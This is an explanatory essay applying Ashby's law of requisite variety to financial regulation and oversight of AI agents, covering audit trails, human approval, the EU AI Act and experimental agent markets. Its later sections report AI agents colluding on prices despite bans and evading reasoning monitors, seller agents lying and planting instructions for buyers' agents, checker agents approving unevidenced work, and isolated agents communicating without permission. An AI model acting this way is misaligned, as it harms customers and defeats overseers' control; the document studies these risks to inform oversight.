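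The system has handled the growing number of events more easily than it has kept to its expected cost. The SEC had expected it to cost about $56 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million and the budget for 2026 was $156 million. SEC figures show, however, that cloud computing costs stayed almost level from 2022 to 2024 while the number of events grew by 41 per cent. Cloud computing costs less than 90 cents per million events.

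FINRA, the securities industry's own regulator, does much of the searching. At the end of 2023, it was analysing more than 500 billion market events a day. If all of its roughly 4,000 employees each looked at one event a second for eight hours, together they would see about one in 4,300. Programs therefore select the events that people look at, as the filter did for the thousand officials, and Jarvis (2025) reports in *FINRA Incorporates AI Into Surveillance, Risk Reviews* that FINRA uses AI extensively for this work. FINRA also leaves part of the response to the firms it oversees. Talib describes in *Expanding Rapid Remediation* how its surveillance teams tell firms about possible technical glitches so that the firms can correct them promptly.

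Even a complete record may not show the order of events. The SEC proposed in November 2026 to take over the audit trail from the 29 exchanges and associations now responsible for it, with comments due by 25 January 2027. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) explains that firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time. If all 610 billion daily events fell within the six and a half hours of normal trading, an average of more than a million would occur every 50 milliseconds. When two firms' programs react to each other faster than that, the firms' clocks may not show which acted first.

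The database also no longer contains customers' names. In January 2026 the SEC allowed the exchanges to remove them, after years of concern about privacy and data theft. An investigator who spots a suspicious pattern must now ask the brokers who made the trades. This slows investigations, but people may reasonably prefer it to a central file on every investor in the country.

### The dog and the frisbee

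The audit trail deals with complex markets by collecting more detail. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, argued in a 2012 speech to central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that regulators often do better with less detail. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) begins with a dog that knows no physics but can catch a frisbee by running at a speed that keeps it at a constant angle in its view. Banking rules had instead become more complex, and the speech compares the international rules, which a committee in Basel writes, to the Tower of Babel.

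Its main evidence concerns two measures of bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The *leverage ratio* divides a bank's capital by its total assets. The *risk-weighted ratio* does the same, but first multiplies each asset by an estimate of its risk. Suppose two banks each have $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets. The first has lent to companies, at a weight of 100 per cent, and the second holds highly rated mortgage securities, at a weight of 20 per cent. The leverage ratio is 4 per cent for both. The risk-weighted ratio is 4 per cent for the first and 20 per cent for the second, which therefore looks five times as safe. But if the mortgage securities lose 5 per cent of their value, the second bank loses $5 billion, which is more than its capital, and it is bankrupt.

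Haldane and Madouros examined the state of about a hundred large banks before the 2008 financial crisis. The leverage ratio helped distinguish banks that later failed from those that survived, but the risk-weighted ratio, which takes far more calculation, did not do so reliably. One reason is that risk estimates need many past cases and banking crises are rare, which is the same difficulty Ashby's observatory had in preparing for a supernova.

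This is consistent with the law of requisite variety, which doesn't require complicated rules, although its popular wording suggests that it does. Capital is a buffer that absorbs a loss whether the cause is a housing slump, a dishonest trader or a flood, so the regulator doesn't have to tell these causes apart.

The dog needs a different explanation, because nothing absorbs the frisbee's movements for it. Its rule is short but produces a new response every moment, as the dog speeds up, slows down or turns to follow the frisbee. Ashby's theorem concerns the number of available responses, not the length of the rule that selects them. The dog's rule still depends on watching the frisbee closely and reacting quickly, which a regulator that checks a bank once a year cannot do.

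Defenders of risk weights reasonably object that if a regulator limits only total assets, a bank can swap government bonds for risky loans that pay more without needing extra capital. The 2008 evidence is weaker than it looks on this point, because many of the banks in it had no binding leverage limit and so had little reason to get around one. Once the leverage ratio becomes the main rule, banks will look for risks that it does not count, and it may predict failures less well. The Basel committee kept the risk weights and added a minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent as a backstop. That seems sensible, since a bank that exploits an error in one measure still has to satisfy the other. A higher minimum would provide a larger capital buffer, though bankers argue that it would also make loans more expensive.

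### Trading programs that learn

The trading programs of 2010 mostly followed strategies that people had written. A program that learns from its own profits may find a strategy that nobody intended. FINRA's 2026 oversight report warned securities firms that an AI agent with a badly designed reward could make decisions that harm investors or markets. Such a program could easily learn to exploit a simple public rule. If selling just before a trading halt is profitable, it may learn to do that, or even to help cause the halt, without any concept of a halt.

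Programs can also learn not to compete. In 2025 the economists Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji published simulations in which trading programs learned by trial and error in an artificial market. The programs came to earn more than they would have under competition, without communicating or being told to cooperate. In some conditions each program learned to trade cautiously because aggressive trading led the others to retaliate. In others they all learned to be overcautious from unlucky early trials. Neither process requires an agreement, which prosecutors usually look for in collusion cases. The simulations do not show how common such behaviour is on real exchanges.

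Price bands and trading halts would not catch this, because prices need not jump. The audit trail would record every order, but each one could look like ordinary caution. To recognise the pattern, an investigator would have to estimate how the same programs would have traded if they had competed, perhaps by running them in a test market. That requires access to the programs, and regulators often do not know which ones firms are using. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, reported that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked agreed definitions and comparable data. Without these, a central bank cannot easily tell whether many firms are relying on the same few models.

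## People who approve the actions of AI agents

Exchanges set rules in advance for when machines must halt trading. For AI agents that write software, pay invoices or sort job applications, the most common safeguard is instead a "human in the loop", a person who reviews what an agent has done or approves what it is about to do. In Ashby's sense, this person regulates the agent only to the extent that their answers depend on what the agent is doing.

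### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page (text as of July 2026) lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| What overseers must be able to do | What this gives them as regulators |
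|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | Information about disturbances |
| Interpret its output correctly | Information about disturbances |
| Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on machines | Readiness to use the responses they have |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Responses to particular decisions |
| Interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure | One response to everything, if the system can stop safely |

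Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require anybody to approve each action. Its closest requirement is for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the system's user acts on it. If each of them would accept one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept one in a hundred. But if both trust the machine's score, they will make the same mistakes and the second person adds little. EU or national law can waive the rule for police, border and asylum authorities.

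No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. *The CASE Framework* gives August 2026 as the starting date, but an amendment published in July 2026 postponed it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products that EU safety law already covers. The preamble to the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), mentions delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations.

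Even then, Article 14 will not apply to every agent. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The list of sensitive uses covers eight areas, such as education and the administration of justice. An agent that orders stock and sets prices for a shop would normally fall outside all of them.

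### The information in a yes or no

A reviewer who can only approve or reject has two responses, so each answer carries at most one bit. It carries a full bit only if both answers are equally likely. If the reviewer approves a share p of all requests, the average answer carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. Suppose that the reviewer approves 95 per cent. An approval then carries only 0.07 bits, because everybody expected it, while a rejection carries 4.32 bits but happens once in twenty requests. The average is 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits. At an approval rate of 99 per cent it falls to 0.08 bits.

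Even 0.29 bits overstates how much a reviewer regulates if the reviewer's answers depend little on the requests. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and three reviewers each reject about 50 of the 1,000.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Information about harm, in bits per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every harmful request | 50 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Recognises half of them | 25 | 25 | 0.07 |
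| Rejects at random | 2.5 on average | 47.5 on average | 0 |

All three approve 95 per cent of requests, so the formula gives each of them 0.29 bits. But the reviewer who rejects at random gives answers that do not depend on the requests, and so regulates nothing by the entropy form of Ashby's law. An approval rate therefore cannot show whether a reviewer is regulating anything, because a careful person overseeing a good agent and a tired person who clicks "no" now and then could both approve 95 per cent of requests.

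Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe the worst case, in which a person's job is to approve a decision the computer has already made. Such a person adds only a "veneer of human oversight" to an automated process.

A small number of bits does not by itself doom the reviewer, though. CME's Stop Logic also had only one bit. If rejecting a request always leaves things in an acceptable state, two responses are enough against any number of different harmful requests, provided the reviewer can tell which ones to reject. (Rejection is a poor response where inaction also does harm, as with a hospital's urgent order for blood.)

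Telling requests apart takes time. A reviewer who receives 500 requests in an eight-hour day has 58 seconds for each. At 10 bits a second, the reviewer can take in nearly 600 bits about a request, but a yes-or-no answer conveys less than one. Reviewers can use more of this capacity if they can say more than yes or no. By Zheng and Meister's estimate of one bit per character, a written instruction of 1,000 characters carries about as much information as 3,500 approvals at 0.29 bits each, although not every word will matter.

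### How developers oversee software agents

Experienced software developers give much of their guidance in writing, before the agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 of them for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

The developers wrote files of standing instructions and lists of things an agent must never delete. Many also drafted a plan with the agent and divided the job into small pieces that they could test separately. One had learned not to leave an agent alone with a large project, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one.

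The developers rarely watched the agents at work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and soon finished. A developer who noticed an agent going off course found that redirecting it was useless, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

Developers did most of their checking at the end. Some read every line, especially when colleagues would depend on the code. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Others relied on shortcuts that reduced what they had to review.

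| Shortcut | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Check the agent's plan instead of its code | The agent followed the plan |
| Check that the code passes its tests | The tests cover everything that matters |
| Skim the code, the summary or the agent's stated reasons | Serious errors are visible at a glance |
| Trust the agent on an unfamiliar subject | The agent is right |

Tests are the most promising of these shortcuts, because a test suite is a second regulator that can check thousands of cases unattended. People still have to put the necessary selection into the tests, even if, as one developer argued, perfect tests would mean nobody needed to look at the code. If the tests for a payroll program never include an employee who changes jobs mid-month, they will not catch a mistake in that employee's pay. If an agent writes the program and its tests, the same misunderstanding can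 end up in both.

Another developer gave the same request to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. This check helps if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but it helps much less if they run on similar models.

Careful reading does not guarantee that a reviewer will catch errors either. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit" to them. A reviewer who cannot recognise an error in Go will approve bad lines as well as good ones, however long they spend reading.

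The interviews show how the developers say they work, but not how many errors they missed. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most had generous budgets and early access to new tools. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to find oversight harder. The developers also delegated fairly small tasks, whereas someone who gives an agent a whole day's work has far more to read afterwards and a stronger reason to skim it.

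### When review makes decisions worse

Approving an agent's actions is tiring because most requests are harmless. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents interrupt users so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. An attentive user would have to follow the agent's plan, its earlier steps and the likely consequences of the next one while trying to do their own work. People are also more likely to agree with a machine if they see its answer before forming their own.

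This position paper gathers other researchers' findings and contains no experiment of its own. It is also not fully independent of the interviews, because Passi helped write both papers and Mitchell and colleagues cite the interviews as evidence about coding agents.

The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* cites classic flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems that an automated system had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. The error rate was around 55 per cent when the pilots could have checked the information that revealed the mistake. That figure does not apply to reviewing an AI agent's invoices, which is a different task, but the studies show that trained people do not always use the right information when they have access to it.

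Whether review improves decisions also depends on how good the agent already is. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all harmful actions and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of harmless ones. The table shows the result for 10,000 requests.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked | Blocked for each one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 250 | 475 | about 2 |
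| 1 per cent | 50 | 495 | about 10 |
| 0.1 per cent | 5 | about 500 | about 100 |

With the poor agent, review is worthwhile if a harmful action is more than twice as bad as a needless refusal. With the best one, the same reviewer does more harm than good unless a harmful action is more than a hundred times as bad. That may well be true of a payment that could empty the company's account, but not of a change to a newsletter's wording. The calculation also overstates the reviewer's performance, because it assumes that someone who sees one harmful request in a thousand stays as alert as someone who sees one in twenty.

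An experiment on human review should therefore compare the machine with a reviewer to the machine alone. It should measure both the harm the reviewer prevents and the useful work they block, not just the number of requests they reject.

Approvals may also change the agents. Companies commonly train AI models on people's reactions to their output. If a tired reviewer approves whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, and the company treats those approvals as signs of success, the model can learn to produce confident summaries instead of sound plans. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility but do not measure it. If it happens, the agent no longer resembles Ashby's player D, which has no aims, because training rewards the agent for getting past the reviewer.

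### The loss of skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are to take over when it fails. A reviewer faces the same problem, because recognising a bad decision often takes the skill needed to make a good one.

The World Economic Forum article gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing any. Suppose this lawyer could at first recognise forty kinds of dangerous omission, but only twenty after two years. They still have the same authority to reject a contract, but their effective variety, the set of responses they will actually use, has shrunk. Their employer may not notice, because a lawyer who spots fewer problems approves more contracts and finishes sooner. A junior colleague who has only ever reviewed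 AI drafts may never have learned to recognise all forty kinds.

There is still little direct evidence that years of supervising AI agents weaken this ability. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of weaker connections between brain regions in people who used a language model to write essays, but these findings fall far short of showing that such people would miss an error in a contract. The fractions trials are more direct evidence because they measured performance, and people who lost their AI assistant did worse than people who had never had one. But the participants were solving problems themselves, not checking a machine's answers.

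One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. People may still adapt, but to do so they need to find out when they were wrong. A driver notices a wrong turn within minutes, but a lawyer may not discover a missing clause until it causes a dispute ten years later.

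Pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot, and the World Economic Forum article recommends similar practice for office workers who supervise AI. This practice takes up some of the time that the AI saves, and the law gives employers only weak reasons to provide it. Under the EU's data protection rules, a person who reviews an important automated decision must have the authority to overrule it and the knowledge to assess it. A lawyer who has lost their skill no longer has that knowledge. But the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act weakened the duty to train staff. The Act had obliged companies to ensure that their employees understood AI, but according to the preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union, they should now take measures to support that understanding.

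### Fewer and better questions

If people cannot review everything well, a company can ask them only about actions that are serious or hard to undo. Suppose 20 of the 500 daily requests would send money or delete records, and the rest would change drafts. A reviewer who sees only those 20 has 24 minutes for each instead of 58 seconds. A program can sort the requests fairly easily, because it only has to recognise the type of action, not judge whether it is wise.

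Steps that look harmless individually can cause harm in combination. For example, an agent might change a supplier's bank details in a draft record, which anyone can reverse, and a week later a routine payment might go to the wrong account. A company that exempts small steps from approval needs another way to find such combinations.

A company can also restrict what the agent can do. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes at a loss. A later version at The Wall Street Journal's headquarters lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A program that refused any sale below cost would have prevented the giveaway and the losses on the cubes without a reviewer. Preventing the fish order would have required another rule, such as a list of permitted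 goods.

Manheim and Homewood point out that engineers routinely use fixed limits for machines too fast for people to supervise, such as the pumps that inject fuel into an engine. These limits work because the engineers can describe every situation in which they have to hold. Nobody can do that for an agent with a general task and access to the internet, so fixed limits work best where the task is narrow.

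Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, turn this into a rule. A company should give an agent more powers only where it has evidence that the agent stays within its bounds, that someone or something detects its failures, and that the system can recover from them. They warn against treating a takeover button as proof of control. By this standard, a coding agent whose every change is easy to test and undo may deserve more freedom than a more capable agent that operates someone's bank account.

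When people have to decide, better design can help them pay attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the agent's, look at related actions together, take breaks and swap tasks. They also recommend that the person who approves a result should not benefit from it.

They also propose planting known errors among the real requests to measure what share of errors a reviewer catches, which can't be determined from the approval rate alone. If a company plants 40 harmful requests in a month and the reviewer rejects ten, the reviewer is catching about a quarter of such requests. The company can then give the reviewer a rest or retraining, or stop relying on the review. But planting errors is also a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers may become good at spotting the planted errors in particular.

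### Machines that absorb variety while people set limits

*The CASE Framework* combines many of these ideas in a design for companies with large numbers of agents. Programs deal with routine deviations. An AI system investigates unusual ones, and so judges the work of other AI systems. The remaining cases go to people, who receive a summary that covers the agent's task, how far the agent has departed from it and a proposed remedy. Only actions with serious consequences need approval in advance. The most serious alarms go straight to the responsible executive, an idea borrowed from Stafford Beer.

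The central rule is

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents),

where G is the factor by which sorting, summaries and AI assistance multiply what people can oversee. Suppose, to keep the units simple, that agents take 50,000 actions a day and a reviewer can examine 500. G must then be at least 100, for instance because a filter passes on one action in a hundred. The rule has to hold at the busiest time as well as on average. If something goes wrong and the agents take 200,000 actions in a day, the same filter passes on 2,000, and the reviewer has 14 seconds for each.

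The rule is a useful reminder to compare workload with capacity before releasing more agents. The number of pairs of agents that might affect each other grows even faster than the number of agents, from 190 pairs among 20 agents to 19,900 among 200. But a company that applies the rule should count only the behaviour that needs a response, and the paper acknowledges that these quantities are hard to estimate. G also doesn't show that the filter does most of the regulating, as it did for the thousand officials.

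The paper also states the condition in entropies, as H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), where O is the overseers' response and A is the agents' behaviour. This version holds whether oversight is good or bad, because the right-hand side is the information that the response gives about the behaviour, which can never exceed the entropy of the response. For example, if overseers approve everything, both sides are zero and the condition still holds.

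In this design, people mainly set limits, including how many errors they will tolerate. For example, a company that accepts errors in 0.5 per cent of 10,000 monthly decisions gives its agents a budget of 50 errors a month. As the agents use up the budget, they lose some of their freedom and more of their decisions go to people. This is a sensible way to tie an agent's powers to its record between periodic audits. However, it sends people the most work when the agents are performing worst, so the company needs reviewers in reserve.

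Three studies accompany the proposal. In the first, AI models and the lead author classified 62 published failures of AI agents. They judged that weak human oversight played some part in 69 per cent of the failures but was the main cause of only two. That number is low partly because the classification rule assigned each failure to the earliest safeguard that could have interrupted it. In the second study, eight of 22 software tools for managing agents fully supported human oversight, and none fully covered the effects of agents on one another.

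The third study rated 35 companies' published descriptions of their agents, and all 35 fell into the lowest of five levels. It treated a safeguard as missing if the company had not described it, so the ratings may partly measure how little companies disclose. The paper predicted that human oversight would usually be the weakest area, but the weakest turned out to be the interaction between agents. It also overestimated how many of the failures would start with oversight or interaction, and it reports both incorrect predictions.

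These studies help show where safeguards are missing, but none tests whether the framework improves human oversight. A company could test this by planting the same errors in the work of comparable teams, some using the framework and some not, and counting how many errors each team catches and how much useful work it blocks.

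## Experimental markets of AI agents

A company that supervises each of its AI agents well may still not foresee what they will do to one another. Several research groups have therefore built small artificial markets in which agents buy, sell and compete, and some groups have tried to regulate these markets.

### Why interaction multiplies variety

If each of n agents has m possible states, the group has up to mⁿ joint states, because any state of one agent can occur together with any state of the others. Ten agents with four states each have up to 4¹⁰ joint states, or about a million. An eleventh agent raises the maximum to about four million.

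This kind of growth does not by itself support the conclusion in *The CASE Framework* that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". In bits, the group's variety is n log₂ m, so the ten agents have 20 bits and the eleventh adds two. The total would be the same if the agents never interacted, and ten officials could then oversee one each. But agents that interact cannot be reduced to independent parts in Ashby's sense, because the harm one does may depend on what the others are doing.

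Suppose ten shops each charge either a low or a high price, which gives 1,024 joint states. One expensive shop does little harm because customers can go next door, but if all ten are expensive, customers have no cheaper shop to go to. An official who looks at a single expensive shop cannot tell these situations apart. If each shop sets its price by a coin toss every morning, all ten will be expensive about once in a thousand days. If nine shops copy the tenth, only two joint states remain, and the harmful one occurs on about half of all days.

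Copying and coordination thus reduce variety, but they can make a bad outcome much more common. They also limit what a larger group can achieve. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* points out that agents with overlapping abilities make a system more reliable but don't widen the range of things it can do.

### Shopping agents that take the first offer

Researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University built one of the larger test markets, described in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). Up to 100 agents shopped for fictional customers, and 300 agents sold for fictional restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want empanadas and free parking, and gained from a purchase only if it included everything they wanted.

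All searches, messages, offers and payments passed through a central system, so the market's operator could observe everything. The operator also allowed only five actions: searching, sending a text, making an offer, paying and fetching messages. The agents' behaviour could still vary widely because the texts were free-form. At one bit per character, a message of 100 characters carries about 100 bits, while a choice among five actions carries at most 2.3.

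In some trials, businesses used this freedom to lie. They invented awards and customer reviews, spread rumours about competitors' hygiene, or disguised text as instructions to the customer's agent. Some of these tricks diverted all payments to the dishonest business when the customers' agents ran on weaker models, such as GPT-4o. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of the tricks.

Every model also chose too hastily. The agents chose the first offer they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third, so a restaurant in such a market gains more from answering quickly than from cooking well.

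When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Sonnet 4. But when the operator gave each agent the three businesses that best suited its customer, the best models came close to the ideal result. Shortening the list, a form of attenuation, helped the agents provided that whoever shortened it knew what the customer wanted.

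The operator could see the lies and the haste, but its five-action rule stopped neither. Making agents wait for three offers before paying might reduce the haste, and records could expose some of the lies. *BazaarBench* (2026), a newer test market in which agents trade on behalf of private individuals, checks what the agents claim and do against recorded ownership, the condition of the goods and earlier commitments. These checks would expose a seller who offers somebody else's bicycle, but not one who exaggerates how well it rides.

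### Sellers that stop competing

Sellers' agents can harm customers without lying. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents could not talk to each other and were not told to cooperate, yet their prices settled above the competitive level, at which neither firm could earn more by changing its own price alone.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and tested three remedies. Garra scored the results on an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the price a monopolist would charge. Agents reached 0.57 when one sentence in their instructions told them not to undermine profitability, and −0.17 when that sentence instead reminded them that lower prices sell more goods. The table shows how the remedies worked on the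 first group.

| Remedy | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| A warning that somebody is monitoring the market | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| A penalty, taken from profits without explanation | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller with random prices near the competitive level | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The penalty grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. To calculate it, the regulator had to know the competitive price, which Garra worked out from the formula for customer demand. No competition authority has such a formula for a real market. The third seller worked best, but it pushed prices below the competitive level, which may be too far, and a real one would need goods to sell. The ranking is tentative because it rests on seven runs per remedy and only one model.

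A regulator can also constrain some of the existing firms. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) simulated six firms of different sizes that chose how much to produce. When the largest one or two had to follow a fixed rule, producing whatever was most profitable given the others' output, prices came close to the competitive level without any constraint on the remaining firms' decisions.

Reading the agents' reasoning is a less reliable way to find collusion. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared nine models in markets with two or three sellers. The most collusive model openly stated that it intended to cooperate, but the model whose stated reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions also kept prices above the competitive level. Honest reasoning therefore does not guarantee competitive prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification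 Requirements* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 agents tended to collude even when told not to. The researchers could also steer the agents towards extreme collusion or fierce competition, and another language model that read the agents' reasoning could not detect the difference.

Inspecting the model and its instructions is also not enough. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the cheapest seller wins every customer. Most conventional learning programs end up near the competitive price in this market, though some need millions of rounds. Language-model agents that saw all past prices, including their rival's, and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits and revised their plans every 25 rounds moved towards competition.

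This suggests that a regulator could limit what pricing agents see. But customers also use public prices to compare shops, and any website that shows a price to a customer also shows it to a competitor's agent.

### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared written rules with enforced ones in a Cournot market, in which firms choose quantities and the total supply determines the price. Two firms could each make up to 100 units a round, divided between two products. They could collude without communicating if each left one product to the other firm.

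Even if the firms chose only whole numbers, each would have 5,151 possible production plans, and the two together would have about 26.5 million joint plans, or 25 bits. The regulator was a simple program that saw the public quantities, prices and market shares. It looked for four warning signs:

- the firms changed their output in the same direction at the same time;
- their outputs stayed unusually similar;
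- one firm dominated a product;
- a firm concentrated on one product.

It could issue a warning, impose a fine, suspend a firm for a few rounds, or credit good behaviour against later fines. Fines ranged from 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit. The rules were public, and before each round the agents could read their status and how to improve it.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market 90 times without rules, 90 times with a ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and 90 times with the enforced rules. They tested three models, alone and in mixed pairs.

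| Regime | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0 per cent | 71.1 per cent |
| Written ban | 44.4 per cent | 68.9 per cent |
| Enforced rules | 5.6 per cent | 24.4 per cent |

The written ban made little difference, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the ban than without any rules. Enforcement reduced collusion much more, but it took 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and almost a quarter of the runs still ended in strong or severe collusion.

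The table makes the result look more impressive than it is, because the study measures collusion by how far firms specialise and dominate products, the same two things the regulator punished. The agents clearly responded to what the regulator measured, but that does not prove customers paid less. The firms' profits fell, but fines account for part of the fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. The prices customers paid would be a better test, since the regulator did not punish high prices directly.

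### Making collusion unprofitable

The enforced rules were meant to work by deterrence. Let Δπ be the extra profit that a firm makes per round by colluding, p the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction, and S the expected cost of the sanction. By the study's condition, collusion does not pay if

pS ≥ Δπ.

If collusion earns an extra $300 a round and the regulator acts in one case out of four, the sanction must cost at least $1,200. The formula counts only one round's gain, so if firms can collude for ten rounds before a sanction takes effect, it must cost at least $12,000.

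A regulator of profit-seeking agents can use deterrence, which is not possible in Ashby's game. Unlike his player D, these agents react to costs, so the regulator can influence which moves they make.

A regulator with only a few responses could restrain firms with millions of joint plans without matching their variety. It reduced the 25 bits of variety in those plans to a few warning signs, and the agents themselves worked out which production plans would avoid a fine. They could still have chosen any plan, so their intrinsic variety was unchanged, but their effective variety shrank. The third seller and the fixed rule for the largest firms also made high prices harder to sustain, and neither required the regulator to answer each strategy separately.

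Penalties do not always change behaviour, however. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied agents outside a market that were supposed to check each other's work. Pairs of agents had begun to approve work without the required evidence, because the rules were impossible to satisfy and approval usually earned a reward. Most continued after the reward ended, and an unexplained penalty had no significant effect. When Cahyono made the rules possible to follow, the same agents immediately returned to proper checking and rejected 133 of 135 faulty pieces of work. A regulator that finds widespread violations should therefore check whether its own rule is workable before raising fines.

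### Building limits into an agent economy

Designers could build constraints into new markets instead of reacting to trouble in existing ones. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes a "sandbox economy", a set of digital markets where agents trade with one another, partly separate from the human economy. The sandbox's *permeability* is how much the two economies can affect each other. The table lists some of the limits discussed in the paper, with the main drawback of each.

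| Limit | How it helps a regulator | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A separate currency for agents, with controls on exchange | A crash among agents spreads less easily to people's savings | Agents cannot freely pay ordinary businesses |
| Verified identities, and credentials that authorities can revoke | One person cannot easily pose as thousands of traders | Newcomers face delays, and users may lose privacy |
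| Automatic holds on suspicious payments | Harm stops while somebody investigates | Some honest payments arrive late |
| Liability for a group of agents as a whole | A court need not establish which agent caused the harm | Careful members may pay for careless ones |

Separation has the most obvious drawback. Tomašev and colleagues say that a completely sealed sandbox "would be useless", since an agent that cannot pay a hotel cannot book a holiday. A limit on exchange is a compromise. If agents can move at most $1 million a day out of the sandbox, a crash can drain no more than that in a day. But once a thousand customers have each spent $1,000 on hotel rooms, the next customer has to wait until the following day.

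Group liability also reduces variety. If ten agents cooperate and something goes wrong, there are 1,023 possible combinations of culprits. A court that treats the group as one body, much as it would a company, does not have to choose among them. Members then have a reason to check whom they work with, though a small firm may decide that joining is too risky.

The proposals for identity and privacy conflict. Tomašev and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that would let an agent show it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its whole budget. This protects the agent's user from a seller who would otherwise raise the price. But if the proofs also prevent observers from linking purchases, an investigator may find it harder to spot a fraud made up of many small transactions.

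No single actor can set the permeability of the whole economy. Each company gains customers by connecting its agents to more of the outside world, even if everyone would be safer with fewer connections. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the available controls depend on which organisational boundaries a connection crosses, and that a link to an agent on the open web may have no governance. A sandbox with one unsupervised exit offers little protection against an agent that looks for a way out, even if every other exit is supervised.

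### Behaviour that nobody listed

Agents may do things that a list of forbidden actions leaves out. When Anthropic's Claude ran the office vending machine, it proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that when somebody told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. This did no harm, but a rulebook for vending machines would have been very unlikely to cover it.

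In a more serious case, the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated without permission in July 2026 (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Regulators must therefore keep checking that agents are isolated from each other.

New models make the regulator's problem harder. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) treats each release as an addition to the set of agents available to traders. A regulator may pick the fairest rules for today's agents, but it does not decide which models are released later. In Ashby's terms, the set of possible disturbances (D) grows after the regulator (R) has chosen its strategy.

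A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it also rules out actions that nobody thought of. But permission to send text is still very broad. Limits on outcomes can be stronger. If a bank enforces a limit of $100 a day on payments from an agent's account, the agent cannot pay out more than that, however original its strategy. The limit does not stop the agent from revealing a customer's medical history, which requires no payment.

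### From two firms to a whole economy

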